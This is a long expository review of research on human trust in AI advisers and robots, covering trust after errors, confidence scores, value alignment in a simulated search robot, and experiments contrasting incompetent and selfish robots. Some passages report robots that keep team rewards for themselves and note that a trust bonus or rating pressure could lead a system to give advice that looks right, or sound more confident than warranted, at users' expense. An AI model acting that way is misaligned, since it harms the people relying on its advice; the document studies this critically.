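Trust depended more on the type of failure and what the robot did next than on whether its failures were alike. Participants considered misplacing a piece or failing to grip one more serious than freezing, and these two failures reduced trust more. After either of them, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged that something had gone wrong, even when it couldn't identify the problem. Acknowledgement made no reliable difference after a freeze. Tabatabaei and colleagues also argue that a serious failure does the most damage when it follows a mild one, but the interaction was not statistically significant (p = .19).

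### How trust changes after errors

Errors can affect trust long after the AI has gone back to normal. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tracked this in 89 people, who each made about 100 judgements. Participants estimated what share of a display was blue or orange, saw a machine's recommendation on most trials, gave a second estimate and then learned the right answer. The researchers calculated the weight people put on the advice from how far they moved towards the recommendation. Someone who first says 48%, sees a recommendation of 56% and settles on 52% has moved 4 of the 8 points, which is a weight of 0.5.

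The machine was accurate at first, then became less accurate than the participants for 20 trials, and then recovered fully. The errors below are average distances from the right answer, in percentage points.

| Phase | Error of first estimate | Machine's error | Weight on advice | Error of final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.58 |
| Inaccurate | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.32 | 2.75 |
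| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 1.79 |

The "simple averaging" in the title refers to how people combine advice with their own estimate on a single trial, not to averaging the machine's past successes and failures, which is closer to the beta model of trust. People mostly moved about the same proportion of the way toward the advice however far it was from their own estimate, rather than dismissing distant advice or taking it as a sign that they were wrong. This pattern best described 63 of the 89 people in the first phase and 50 in the last, but only 36 in both.

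The weight people gave the advice changed with experience and recovered only partly. Their own first estimates had improved by the last phase, which gave them a reason to rely less on advice. But their final estimates were worse than in the first phase, so they had cut back too far. Even at the start they used too little of the advice, since copying the machine exactly would have reduced their average error from 1.58 to 0.75.

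Love and colleagues suggest a reason why people lose trust faster than they regain it. One wild recommendation is enough to show that a machine isn't always close to the truth, but an erratic machine is sometimes right by luck, so one good recommendation doesn't show that a machine is reliable. In this experiment, about 15% of the inaccurate machine's recommendations would have been as close to the truth as the accurate machine's always were.

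That can explain a delay, but not such a long one. The chance of three close recommendations in a row from the inaccurate machine was about 0.15³, or 1 in 300, and participants saw at least 20 in the last phase. Perhaps they believed that the machine was working again but reasonably worried that it would break down a second time.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, found a similarly slow recovery when an AI had been confidently wrong. Participants saw a simulated AI's answers to 60 questions, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. Normally the AI was right 70% of the time and its confidence was higher when it was right. For one group, questions 11 to 15 all had wrong answers with confidence of at least 70%. This group's bets averaged 5 cents,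 compared with 7 cents for people who saw no such answers. In the last 20 questions, the gap was still about 1.5 cents.

Another group saw five right answers with low confidence. Their bets fell less, but they still earned less afterwards, 4.2 cents per question against 5.2 for people who had seen only normal answers. An AI can therefore do damage without making a mistake if its confidence scores mislead people about when it is right. When the AI was confidently wrong only about mathematics or only about trivia, bets fell on both subjects, but further on the affected one.

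These bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI because participants bet on their own judgement of each answer. Someone certain that the AI was wrong could bet the full 10 cents, so a low bet shows that the participant was unsure whether to believe the answer, which is not quite the same as distrust. The confidently wrong answers also added errors, since five normal questions would have included 1.5 wrong answers on average. We therefore can't tell how much of the loss came from the misplaced confidence and how much from the extra mistakes.

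Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found that an automated aid's failures affected trust more strongly than its correct recommendations did. But trust can still move towards the right level if people have enough experience with a consistent system. *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, by Dreslin and Baweja, reviews a factory inspection task in which people at first trusted an aid less than its accuracy justified, but their trust gradually came to match it.

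### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

A popular explanation for steep losses of trust is that people expect machines to be perfect, a belief researchers call the perfect automation schema. People know that humans make mistakes, the argument goes, so they forgive a colleague for an error that would make them distrust a machine. The schema often comes up alongside algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than a person.

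The best-known evidence for algorithm aversion comes from five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), with more than 2,000 participants. According to Dreslin and Baweja, human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the algorithm's for students' performance, and 90% to 97% more for rankings of US states by airline passengers. Participants often preferred the human forecasts even after seeing that the algorithm did better.

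But people can avoid algorithms even if they never expected them to be perfect. They may think that a person will learn from a mistake and that an algorithm will not. To test whether people expect machines to be perfect, we need to know whether they start with more trust in a machine than in a human, and whether they lose more of it after the same failure.

In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues told participants in a simulated medical X-ray task that their support came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI second and the novice least. Trust fell after failures and recovered when the support became perfect again, and participants were no less forgiving of the AI than of the humans.

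This counts against the idea that people expect perfection from AI in particular. It is still compatible with the older findings on algorithm aversion, because Dietvorst and colleagues studied whether people would choose an algorithm over a human, and someone can forgive an AI and still prefer a person. Expectations may also have changed, since people who have used chatbots have seen them make plenty of mistakes and may be less likely to assume that a computer is always right.

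### Confidence scores

If people are slow to work out when an AI is reliable, confidence scores might help. Many systems attach one to each answer. The scores are well calibrated if they match how often the AI is right, so that answers with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. Score calibration is a property of the AI, while trust calibration also depends on the user.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how much good and bad confidence scores affect people's decisions in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. In the study, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle alone, they saw advice from a simulated AI, given with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 50% of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% alone. On eight puzzles the AI's confidence was well calibrated, meaning high when it was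 right and low when it was wrong. On seven it was the other way round, and on the remaining five it was medium.

The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence was well calibrated, but by only 2 points when it was misleading. People were more likely to give up a correct answer for wrong advice when the AI was highly confident. Confidence made a bigger difference when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. They accepted the advice more often than they rejected it when confidence was high, and rejected it far more often when confidence was low.

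In a sense, the participants behaved sensibly, since it is reasonable to take confident advice more seriously and the experimenters had made the labels misleading. But everyone saw both kinds of label from the same AI, so the study compares individual puzzles, not whole AI systems. Across the session, eight labels were accurate and seven were misleading, which made them close to useless. We don't know what people would do after long experience with an AI whose confidence was always well calibrated or always poorly calibrated.

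The two conditions also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the 18-point gap may come from the puzzles themselves. The direction of the result is easy to believe, but its size may not carry over to other tasks.

Participants' ratings showed that they had only a slight sense of which labels were misleading. On a four-point scale of usefulness, well-calibrated advice averaged 2.21 and misleading advice 2.09. The gap between high-confidence and low-confidence advice was much larger, at 2.48 against 1.87. This gives a developer who wants good ratings a reason to make an AI sound more confident than it should.

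Some evidence suggests that exaggerated confidence can even help. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than its accuracy justified, perhaps because people often misread probabilities. However, Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the study did not cover effects over time. An exaggerated confidence score may persuade someone to accept a good answer, but once they have caught the AI being confidently wrong, they may doubt its next answer.

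## A search robot that weighs safety and speed differently from its user

In the experiments on errors, a missile hit or missed and a puzzle had one correct answer, so researchers could count an AI's mistakes without asking what its users wanted. But when a search team decides whether to enter a building at once or wait for protection, the better choice depends partly on how much risk its members will accept to save time. Shreyas Bhat, Joseph Lyons, Cong Shi and Jessie Yang modelled how a person's trust in a robot changes when it advises on such choices, and tested their ideas on simulated users and on students.

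### The task and the weights

A soldier searches a town for gunmen, one building at a time. A drone first scans each building and reports the chance of a threat. A robot then advises the soldier either to send in an armoured vehicle first or to go straight in, and the soldier decides. The vehicle protects her completely but takes time to deploy.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, assign numbers to these outcomes in their simulation. The soldier loses 10 units of health by meeting a gunman unprotected, and sending the vehicle takes 10 units of time whether or not anyone is inside. The soldier multiplies health losses by one weight and time losses by another, and the two weights add up to 1. The robot has its own weights, which may differ from the soldier's.

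Suppose the soldier gives health a weight of 0.7 and time a weight of 0.3. Meeting a gunman unprotected then carries a penalty of 7 for her, and sending the vehicle carries a penalty of 3. If the chance of a threat is p, going straight in has an average penalty of 7p, so she wants the vehicle whenever p is above 3/7, or about 43%. For a robot with the reverse weights, the penalty is 7 for sending the vehicle and 3 for an unprotected encounter, so going straight in is better by its weights even when a gunman is certain to be inside.

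Different weights can lead to the same advice. With a health weight of 0.6, the vehicle is worth sending when the chance of a threat is above 67%. With a health weight of 0.9, it is worth sending above 11%. The simulated scans mostly put the chance near 10% or 90%. At exactly 10% and 90%, the two health weights lead to the same advice, so a soldier could have quite different priorities from the robot and not notice.

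### Trust as a running count

The trust model comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. They represent a person's trust at any moment as a beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust). Two numbers, a and b, determine its shape. The model's prediction of the trust that the person will report is the distribution's average:

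trust = a / (a + b)

Each person has a starting value for a and for b, an amount that each success adds to a, and an amount that each failure adds to b.

Say that a starts at 6 and b at 4, so trust is 6/10, or 0.60. If a success adds 1 to a, it raises trust to 7/11, or 0.64. If a failure adds 2 to b, it lowers trust to 6/12, or 0.50. Someone who starts at 60 and 40 also has a trust of 0.60, but the same failure only lowers it to 60/102, or 0.59. The ratio of a to b therefore determines the level of trust, and their sum determines how much a new event changes it. The sum grows with every interaction, so later events change trust less. This is how Guo and Yang reproduce the finding that trust stabilises with experience.

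Trust may stabilise at the wrong level. If a person counts failures double and a machine succeeds with probability r, her trust approaches r / (r + 2(1 − r)). For a machine that succeeds 80% of the time, that is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67, so her trust would settle below the machine's success rate however long she used it. Whether this is undertrust depends on the stakes, since counting failures double is reasonable when a failure does twice as much harm as a success does good.

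In the model, the order of events also has no effect on trust, so five failures followed by five successes lead to the same trust as the reverse. Old failures never leave the count, so trust recovers slowly after a run of failures, much as it did in the colour-judgement experiment by Love and colleagues. But Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability is constant, and someone who knows that an engineer has repaired the machine has good reason to start a new count.

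Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. Its predictions differed from people's reported trust by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. The predictions relied on each person's first ten trust reports and every tenth report after that. The model fit some people poorly, including those whose trust swung up and down in a way it couldn't predict and four who reported almost no trust throughout.

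In those data, a success meant that a drone had correctly detected a threat or its absence, so the model described how people respond to reliability. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) instead counted advice as a success if following it at that site brought a better reward than doing the opposite. They had 45 adults search 100 houses and report their trust after each one. The model's typical error was 0.13, larger than in the drone data, although the task also differed.

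The same three types of people appeared, which the researchers call Bayesian decision makers (whose trust follows the model), oscillators and disbelievers. Disbelievers, who ended up trusting machines least, had lower expectations of automation than the other two groups. This result does not fit well with the idea that high expectations lead to disappointment.

In the 2024 version, Bhat and colleagues count a recommendation as a success if it serves the user at least as well as the alternative would have, given how she weighs health and time. The robot's own weights determine what it recommends but don't affect the score. Whether she follows the advice doesn't affect the score either. For example, if the robot advises going straight in but she sends the vehicle anyway, and this saves her from a gunman, the recommendation still counts as a failure.

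### Ten sites

In an invented example of this scoring, the soldier searches ten sites and weighs health at 0.7 and time at 0.3. Her trust starts at a = 6 and b = 4. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 2 to b.

A robot that reverses the user's weights on safety and speed never advises her to use the protective vehicle. This suits her at an empty site, where the vehicle would waste time. At a site with a threat, the robot fails because following its advice would give her a loss of 7, compared with 3 if she used the vehicle. Another robot shares her weights but makes a mistake at two sites, for example by misreading the scan.

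| Robot | Failures | Final a | Final b | Final trust | Share of advice that served her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse weights, 7 sites with threats | 7 | 9 | 18 | 0.33 | 30% |
| Reverse weights, 3 sites with threats | 3 | 13 | 10 | 0.57 | 70% |
| Her weights, 2 mistakes | 2 | 14 | 8 | 0.64 | 80% |

The robot with the reverse weights may have read every scan correctly, in which case a test of its threat detection alone would score it at 100%. By its own weights, all ten of its recommendations were also right, and if the model scored it by those weights, trust would rise to 16/20, or 0.80. The user's actual trust falls to 0.33 in the dangerous town, which is good calibration because the advice served her only three times in ten.

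In this model, misalignment reduces trust more than unreliability does when conflicts of preference outnumber errors. If only one of the ten sites had a threat, however, the robot with the reverse weights would fail once and finish at 15/21, or 0.71, ahead of the aligned robot that made two mistakes. The soldier would then trust a robot that puts her safety second more than one that shares her priorities, because she would have had little chance to discover the difference.

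### How the robot infers what its user wants

Users rarely say how they weigh safety against speed, so the robot has to infer the weights from what they do. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it works backwards from a person's choices to the rewards that would explain them. The robot starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights, and updates it after each of the user's decisions.

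To do this, the robot needs a theory of how people respond to advice. Bhat and colleagues assume that the user follows a recommendation with a probability equal to her trust. Otherwise she chooses for herself, usually picking the option with the lower expected loss according to how she weighs safety and speed. She may therefore do what the robot advised without relying on its advice.

Suppose half of the soldiers are cautious and give health a weight of 0.7, while the other half are hurried and give it 0.3. Suppose also that trust is 0.6, the scan reads 90%, and the robot advises going straight in. Under the simulation's settings, a cautious soldier who chooses for herself would send the vehicle about 96% of the time, and a hurried one about 1% of the time.

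If this soldier sends the vehicle, the robot should become 99% sure that she is the cautious kind. If she goes in as advised, the probability that she is cautious falls only from 50% to 38%, because a cautious soldier would also go in 61% of the time, out of trust or chance, and a hurried one 99% of the time. With trust at 0.9, it would fall only to 47.5%. Such a robot therefore learns most about its user's values when she overrules it, and very little when she trusts it enough to do whatever it recommends.

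The assumption that trust leads directly to compliance is doubtful. The Army aviators' trust ratings did not predict how much they used their automation, and the aviators complied with prompts more when busy. If a soldier follows advice because she is overloaded, the robot will treat her compliance as evidence about her values. Bridgwater, Giuliani and colleagues (2020), in *Examining profiles for robotic risk assessment*, likewise found that how much people question a robot's decisions does not accurately measure their trust.

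### Simulated users in safe and dangerous towns

Bhat and colleagues paired simulated users and robots with every combination of weights for safety and speed, in a town where 30% of sites held a threat and in one where 70% did. Trust at the end of the mission was lowest when a risk-averse user had a risk-taking robot or the other way round. These mismatches reduced trust much more in the town with more threats, while in the other town even a badly matched robot kept most of its user's trust.

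This is because the number of threats among the ten sites determines how often the soldier and robot disagree. A cautious soldier and a hasty robot disagree only where there is a threat. The same is true of a hasty soldier and a cautious robot, provided the scans are accurate, because the cautious robot also recommends going straight into buildings that look empty. Bhat and colleagues conclude that value alignment is necessary for trust only when risk is high. It may be more accurate to say that alignment matters when differences in values often lead to different advice, which in this task happens when risk is high. A scheduling assistant, for example, could conflict with its user's priorities many times a day without putting anyone in danger.

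The simulation also included robots that learned and adopted their users' weights, and these kept trust high whatever the user preferred. A robot that gave equal weight to health and time did just as well with users who cared more about speed, because protection was never worth the delay under its weights. It lost the trust of users who cared more about health, especially where threats were common.

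Contrary to the overall pattern, trust was generally low when the user and the robot were both extremely risk-averse, even though their values matched. The robot based its advice on expected outcomes, before anyone knew what was inside the buildings, but the simulated user judged the advice by what actually happened. An extremely cautious robot sends the vehicle into many buildings that turn out to be empty, and each time the user sees only a delay.

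We can see how harsh this is with ten sites where the scan reads 10% and one site has a gunman. Suppose the user and the robot both give health a weight of 0.95. The average loss per site is 0.95 for going straight in and 0.5 for using the vehicle, so the robot recommends the vehicle every time, as the user would want beforehand. Her total loss over the ten sites is 5 if she follows the advice and 9.5 if she ignores it. But the vehicle turns out to have been unnecessary at nine sites, so the model records nine failures and one success, and trust drops from 0.60 to 7/29, or about 0.24.

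A robot that recommended going straight in everywhere would have nine successes and one failure, and trust would rise to 15/21, or 0.71, although the user's losses would be almost twice as large. This should concern anyone who builds robots to seek trust. To encourage their robot to gain trust early, Bhat and colleagues (2022) gave it a bonus whenever its advice counted as a success, and the bonus shrank as the mission went on. At these ten sites, a large enough bonus would push the robot towards advice that usually looks right but is worse for the user on average.

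Real people may not judge advice this way. Few homeowners think insurance was bad advice because their house didn't burn down. The model also gives a short unnecessary delay the same weight as an injury, whereas a person might care little about nine delays but remember the one time there was a gunman. Based on their result, Bhat and colleagues argue that a robot shouldn't always match its user's values completely, particularly when she is extremely cautious, and suggest looking for a middle ground. But if the problem is that users judge advice by its outcome, the robot could instead show the user, before she enters, why a 10% risk is worth a short delay.

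### Two experiments with students

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 54 University of Michigan students, 30 in the first and 24 in the second. Students searched 40 sites in a 3D game. If they met a gunman without the protection of an armoured vehicle, they lost 5 points of health, but deploying the vehicle took about 15 seconds. After each site, they moved a slider to report their trust in the robot's recommendations.

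Each student completed three missions, each with a different robot, in an order that varied between students. One robot assumed that the student shared its weights. Another inferred the student's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still based its advice on its own weights. A third inferred the student's weights and adopted them.

The experiments differed in the robot's prior. In the first, the prior came from earlier participants in the same task, who mostly cared more about health than time. In the second, the robot began with all weights equally likely.

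| Prior | Robot | Average trust (0–1) | Advice followed (of 40) | Intention to rely (1–7) | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Doesn't learn | 0.73 | 36.0 | 4.34 | 36.9 | 61.5 |
| Informed | Learns, keeps own weights | 0.71 | 35.3 | 4.10 | 34.5 | 60.3 |
| Informed | Learns and adopts | 0.72 | 36.0 | 3.70 | 39.0 | 55.8 |
| Uninformed | Doesn't learn | 0.42 | 28.2 | 2.16 | 38.2 | 45.9 |
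| Uninformed | Learns, keeps own weights | 0.45 | 28.7 | 2.38 | 39.8 | 49.1 |
| Uninformed | Learns and adopts | 0.65 | 35.6 | 3.58 | 31.1 | 51.6 |

With an uninformed prior, adopting the student's weights raised average trust from 0.42 to 0.65 (p < .001). Students also followed more of the advice, found the mission less taxing and said they would rely on the robot more. Trust in the robot that didn't learn dropped to 0.33 by the end of the mission. This drop fits the simulation, since 23 of the 40 sites held a threat.

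The robot that inferred how students weighed safety against speed, but didn't adopt their weights, did hardly any better than the robot that inferred nothing. Inferring what users want doesn't help them much if the advice stays the same.

With an informed prior, trust was about the same for all three robots. Bhat and colleagues think the prior was so close to the students' values that the robot had little left to learn. If so, students needed a robot whose values fitted theirs, and it didn't matter whether the robot had learned those values from them or from people like them. The informed prior worked because the students were fairly similar. If half of a robot's users had a health weight of 0.8 and half had a weight of 0.2, the average of 0.5 would describe none of them.

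Different students took part in each experiment, and the prior wasn't randomly assigned within a single group, so the comparison between the experiments needs some care. But the same robots produced a large difference in one experiment and almost none in the other, and differences between two groups of students from one university seem unlikely to explain that.

In the first experiment, students unexpectedly intended to rely less on the robot that adopted their weights than on the one that didn't learn (3.70 against 4.34, p = .012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adapting robot's small adjustments made it less predictable. That is plausible, since a robot that keeps changing to suit its user may be harder to predict than one with stable, slightly different priorities. But they didn't measure predictability, and intended reliance was the only one of seven measures that differed. If there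 were no real differences, at least one of seven independent tests would still come out significant about 30% of the time.

### More trust without a measurably better mission

Adopting the students' weights did not significantly improve performance in either experiment. The score combined the health and time remaining at the end, weighted by the priorities each student had stated beforehand. In the second experiment it rose from 45.9 to 51.6, but scores varied so much between students that a sample of 24 could easily miss a real difference of that size. Students still felt they performed better with the robot that used their weights.

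In their chapter on the second experiment, Bhat and colleagues suggest that performance barely changed because the game showed students the chance of a threat and the average search times, which was usually enough for them to decide for themselves. Students behaved much the same with all three robots, and only the robot that adopted their weights learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway.

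The experiment therefore can't show whether students trusted the robot because it shared their priorities or because it kept giving the answer they had already reached. A robot that ignored the scan and copied each student's habits might have earned the same ratings. Distinguishing these explanations would require a robot with information the students didn't have, so that its advice, though based on their values, would sometimes contradict their first choice. The robot in the experiment had some prior knowledge of where threats were likely, but apparently not enough to make its advice valuable.

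The higher trust may still have been warranted, because advice is better when it suits a student's values, even if she could have managed alone. But apart from a lighter workload, these students gained little from relying on the robot.

### Misjudging a partner's appetite for risk

The weights describe how much someone cares about health and time. People also differ in how they respond to uncertainty, and a robot that mispredicts this response can get in their way. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) describes a cup-stacking task in which people could build a stable tower for a guaranteed reward or an unstable one with a higher average reward. They overwhelmingly chose the stable tower. A robot that modelled people as roughly rational prepared for the unstable tower, interfered with its partner and had to plan again. A robot that modelled people's risk aversion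 predicted the stable tower and helped finish it faster.

A robot that models risk aversion may misjudge its partner's attitude to risk. Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang examined this problem in a paper for *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. They trained one robot to work with risk-averse partners and another to work with risk-seeking ones, then paired each robot with both kinds of people, giving two matched and two mismatched combinations. The analysis covered 38 people, who each played seven games in which they and the robot pursued a target together while facing possible penalties.

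Teams with a mismatched robot earned less and completed fewer games successfully, both in simulations and with people. Participants rated the mismatched robot as less trustworthy, and their trust in it declined over time. The robots' adjustments also led teams to take more risks when the person was risk-averse and fewer when the person was risk-seeking.

The mismatch hurt performance in this task but not in the search task, because a soldier can ignore bad advice and follow her own plan, while someone who has to catch a target together with a robot fails if the robot goes the other way. Smith and Zhang therefore can't separate the trust people lost because the robot misread them from the trust they lost because they kept failing.

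The researchers created the two kinds of people by telling some participants to expect a high chance of a large penalty and others a low chance of a small one, then excluding eight who did not behave accordingly. This matters because someone who hears that penalties are likely and severe may play safe without being risk-averse. In that case, the robot was wrong about its partner's beliefs rather than her preferences. Both mistakes produce unwanted behaviour, but giving the person better information can correct only a false belief.

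A robot could infer its user's attitude to risk as they work together, rather than guess it in advance. In the simulations in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, an agent that did this coordinated better with its partners than one that assumed its partner was rational. Human partners may be less consistent than simulated ones, however.

Designers who know nothing about their users may want to err towards caution. Bridgwater and colleagues advise against risk-seeking behaviour in remotely operated robots for hazardous places, and expect the choice among the other risk profiles to make no significant difference to trust. The beta model doesn't capture this asymmetry, since it counts a delay and an injury equally as failures.

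### One kind of failure

When the robot sends the soldier into danger, the model raises b by 2, whether the robot misread the scan or read it correctly and chose to save time. The worked example therefore compared misalignment with unreliability by counting failures, which is fair only if both kinds affect people's trust equally. They may not. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, found that the same explosion affected people's trust differently depending on whether their partner explained it as a sensor error or a deliberate choice.

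The model could easily add different amounts to b for an error and a conflict of preference. If an error still added 2 but a conflict added 3, the robot with the reverse weights would finish the safer town, with its three threats, at 13/26, or 0.50 instead of 0.57. Researchers could then estimate both amounts from people's trust reports, but only if participants could tell which kind of failure they had seen, and in the search game they often couldn't. A student whose robot sent her towards a gunman could see that the advice was bad for her, but not whether the robot had misjudged the danger or had judged it correctly and given more weight to speed.

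## Equal losses from incompetence and from selfishness

To test whether people judge a selfish robot more harshly than an incompetent one, experimenters must make the cause of each loss obvious and keep the losses equal. Zahra Rezaei Khavas, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Lowell built an online game to do this, described in *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022).

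About 100 people played ten rounds of searching a grid for targets alongside a robot. A gold star added 100 points to the team's score, and a red circle subtracted 100. A pink triangle also subtracted 100 points from the team's score, but it added 100 to the individual score of whoever collected it. A robot that collected red circles was therefore bad at its job, while one that collected pink triangles raised its own score by lowering the team's.

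Players couldn't watch the robot search. At the end of each round, they decided whether to add its score to the team's or discard it, which was the measure of reliance. Only then did they learn what the robot had collected. After the last round, players filled in the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, whose capacity score these researchers call performance trust.

The team lost the same amount with either robot, but the selfish one also gained 100 points for itself each time. A player might resent being outscored as well as being let down. Trivedi and colleagues report preliminary results that people reacted differently to the two kinds of violation and that the moral one had a significant effect on trust, but they give no figures.

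Their own paper is a plan to move the game into a realistic 3D office. Players of the original had to memorise what each shape was worth, so the new version replaces the star with a fire extinguisher, the circle with a fire and the triangle with a "life potion". The researchers planned to have about 100 new people play it in person, and expected them to trust the robot at least as much as in 2D. The paper has no results from the 3D game, so it doesn't show whether realism changes the effect. The new objects may also change how players interpret the selfish act, because drinking a life potion during a fire could look more like self-preservation than greed.

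### Coins kept and coins never found

Robinette's group later replaced the targets with coins. Nagy (2023), in *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, describes this version in detail and partly replicates it. A player and Pepper, a humanoid robot shown as a picture, search a maze for 30 seconds in each of seven rounds. Each then chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to add their coins to the team score or keep them. The team scores only if both contribute. A good team score earns a $1.40 bonus, while a good individual score earns $0.40.

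Pepper proposes working as a team, and for three rounds it finds coins and shares them. From the fourth round on, the team scores zero each round, either because the incompetent Pepper finds no coins to share or because the selfish Pepper finds three to five and keeps them.

Robinette's group found that selfishness did more damage overall. Selfishness lowered moral trust more, while incompetence lowered performance trust more. Players were also less willing to share with the selfish robot and took longer to decide. Nagy's replication had 51 participants, whose robot offered no apology or explanation. All ratings below are out of 7.

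| Measure | Incompetent robot | Selfish robot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | 3.81 | 3.62 | .590 |
| Competent | 3.90 | 5.05 | .004 |
| Reliable | 3.61 | 3.26 | .295 |
| Ethical | 4.00 | 3.10 | .018 |
| Transparent | 3.87 | 3.26 | .043 |
| Benevolent | 3.70 | 2.91 | .017 |
| Honesty, last round | 5.14 | 2.54 | < .001 |

People thought the selfish robot was more competent but less ethical than the incompetent one. These differences offset each other in the average, so overall trust in the two robots was about the same. Differences also canceled out in the average for Rosa and Karl, the two invented users of scheduling assistants.

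People also shared less with the selfish robot in the last round, when 17 of 28 kept their coins, compared with 5 of the 23 people with the incompetent robot. Nagy reports no significant difference in sharing (p = .272), but the test was poorly suited to this question because it compared seven percentages for each robot, one per round, and four of those rounds came before anyone could have reacted to a violation. Comparing the 51 people's choices in the last round gives a p-value of about .01. In Nagy's full study of 217 people, which added robots that apologised or made excuses, players again shared less with a selfish robot and were less willing to work with it in future.

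The evidence therefore shows that people both rated and treated the two robots differently, but not that they were too hard on the selfish one. By the last round, the incompetent robot had found nothing three times in a row, and sharing with it had earned the player nothing, yet 18 of 23 people still shared. They may have been too hopeful about it, or felt they owed something to a teammate that was trying. Likewise, people who kept their coins from the selfish robot may have been punishing it as well as predicting what it would do.

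### Evidence of skill and evidence of character

One possible explanation comes from research, summarised by Nagy, on how people judge one another. People give more weight to good evidence than bad when judging competence, but do the opposite when judging integrity. Skilled people sometimes fail, so a failure doesn't show that someone lacks skill. But people think that someone with integrity is always honest, while someone without it is honest only when that benefits them. A single dishonest act therefore seems to show that a person lacks integrity.

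Suppose a skilled teammate solves a hard puzzle 40% of the time and an unskilled one 2% of the time. If we initially think a new teammate is equally likely to be either, one success raises the probability that she is skilled to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02), or 95%. One failure lowers it only to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.98), or 38%.

Now suppose a selfish teammate keeps the team's coins 40% of the time and an honest one 2% of the time. From the same starting point, one round of sharing raises the probability that the teammate is honest to 62%, and one round of keeping the coins lowers it to 5%. It would then take seven rounds of sharing in a row to bring the probability back above 50%. By comparison, a single success after the failure on the puzzle would raise the probability of skill to 92%.

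The difference in this example comes entirely from how often each kind of teammate does each thing, not from anyone being unforgiving, and different rates could eliminate or reverse it. If skilled people solve an easy puzzle 98% of the time and unskilled people solve it 60% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that a teammate is skilled to 5%, the same as the probability that a teammate is honest after one selfish act.

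The ratings from the coin game fit this explanation. For the first three rounds, people rated the robot's honesty and performance close to the maximum. The average honesty rating fell to 3.00 immediately after the first selfish act. The incompetent robot's average performance rating was still 5.45 after the first round in which it found nothing, and fell to 3.91 only after three more such rounds.

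After that first violation, people also rated the selfish robot's performance lower than the incompetent robot's (4.31 against 5.45, p = .033), even though the selfish robot had found four coins and the incompetent one had found none. Nagy suggests that people took "performance" to mean performance as a teammate. If so, the robot's selfishness lowered a rating meant to measure skill, and asking two separate questions isn't enough to measure the two kinds of trust separately.

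### Does a machine have a character to reveal?

The explanation might not carry over to robots, because a robot has no greed to resist. But even a player who thinks of Pepper as just a machine can use a selfish act to predict its behaviour. If the robot keeps its coins once, the player has learned something about its programming, and a program is likely to do the same thing again in the same circumstances.

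By the same reasoning, a machine's failures are also more informative. We expect a person to have off days, but when software gets something wrong, we may expect it to get every similar case wrong. The gap between failures of skill and breaches of principle should therefore be narrower for machines than for people. Kox and colleagues cite earlier research that fits this prediction, in which people judged failures of ability more harshly in robots than in humans, and breaches of integrity or benevolence more harshly in humans. Their own experiment found no difference between human and robotic partners, but it had only 22 people in each group, and both partners were characters on a screen that participants couldn't talk to.

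People seem to judge a robot as less moral even when they don't see it as humanlike. Nagy's participants gave Pepper low ratings for human traits such as curiosity and friendliness, averaging no more than 3.10 out of 7 in any condition, and one complained about having to rate the intentions of a programmed object. They still rated the selfish robot as much less honest. *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots* (Frazier-Young, McCurry and Zish, 2022) found that people attributed less agency to a robot that broke norms, and trusted it less. We might have expected them to attribute more agency to the misbehaving robot if moral blame depended on seeing a mind at work. In that study, people who attributed more agency to a robot also trusted it more, whether it behaved well or badly.

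How a robot presents itself may affect which kind of violation people think they have seen. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes an experiment in which people talked with a Pepper robot while researchers recorded their brain activity, levels of the hormone oxytocin, trust ratings and how often they changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion. Mistakes reduced trust in the expressive robot more than in an expressionless one. In IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, the researchers argue that expressive behaviour makes people treat a technical malfunction as a social violation. If they are right, making a robot lifelike to win trust also leads people to judge it more harshly when it malfunctions.

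### Unethical teammates and broken promises

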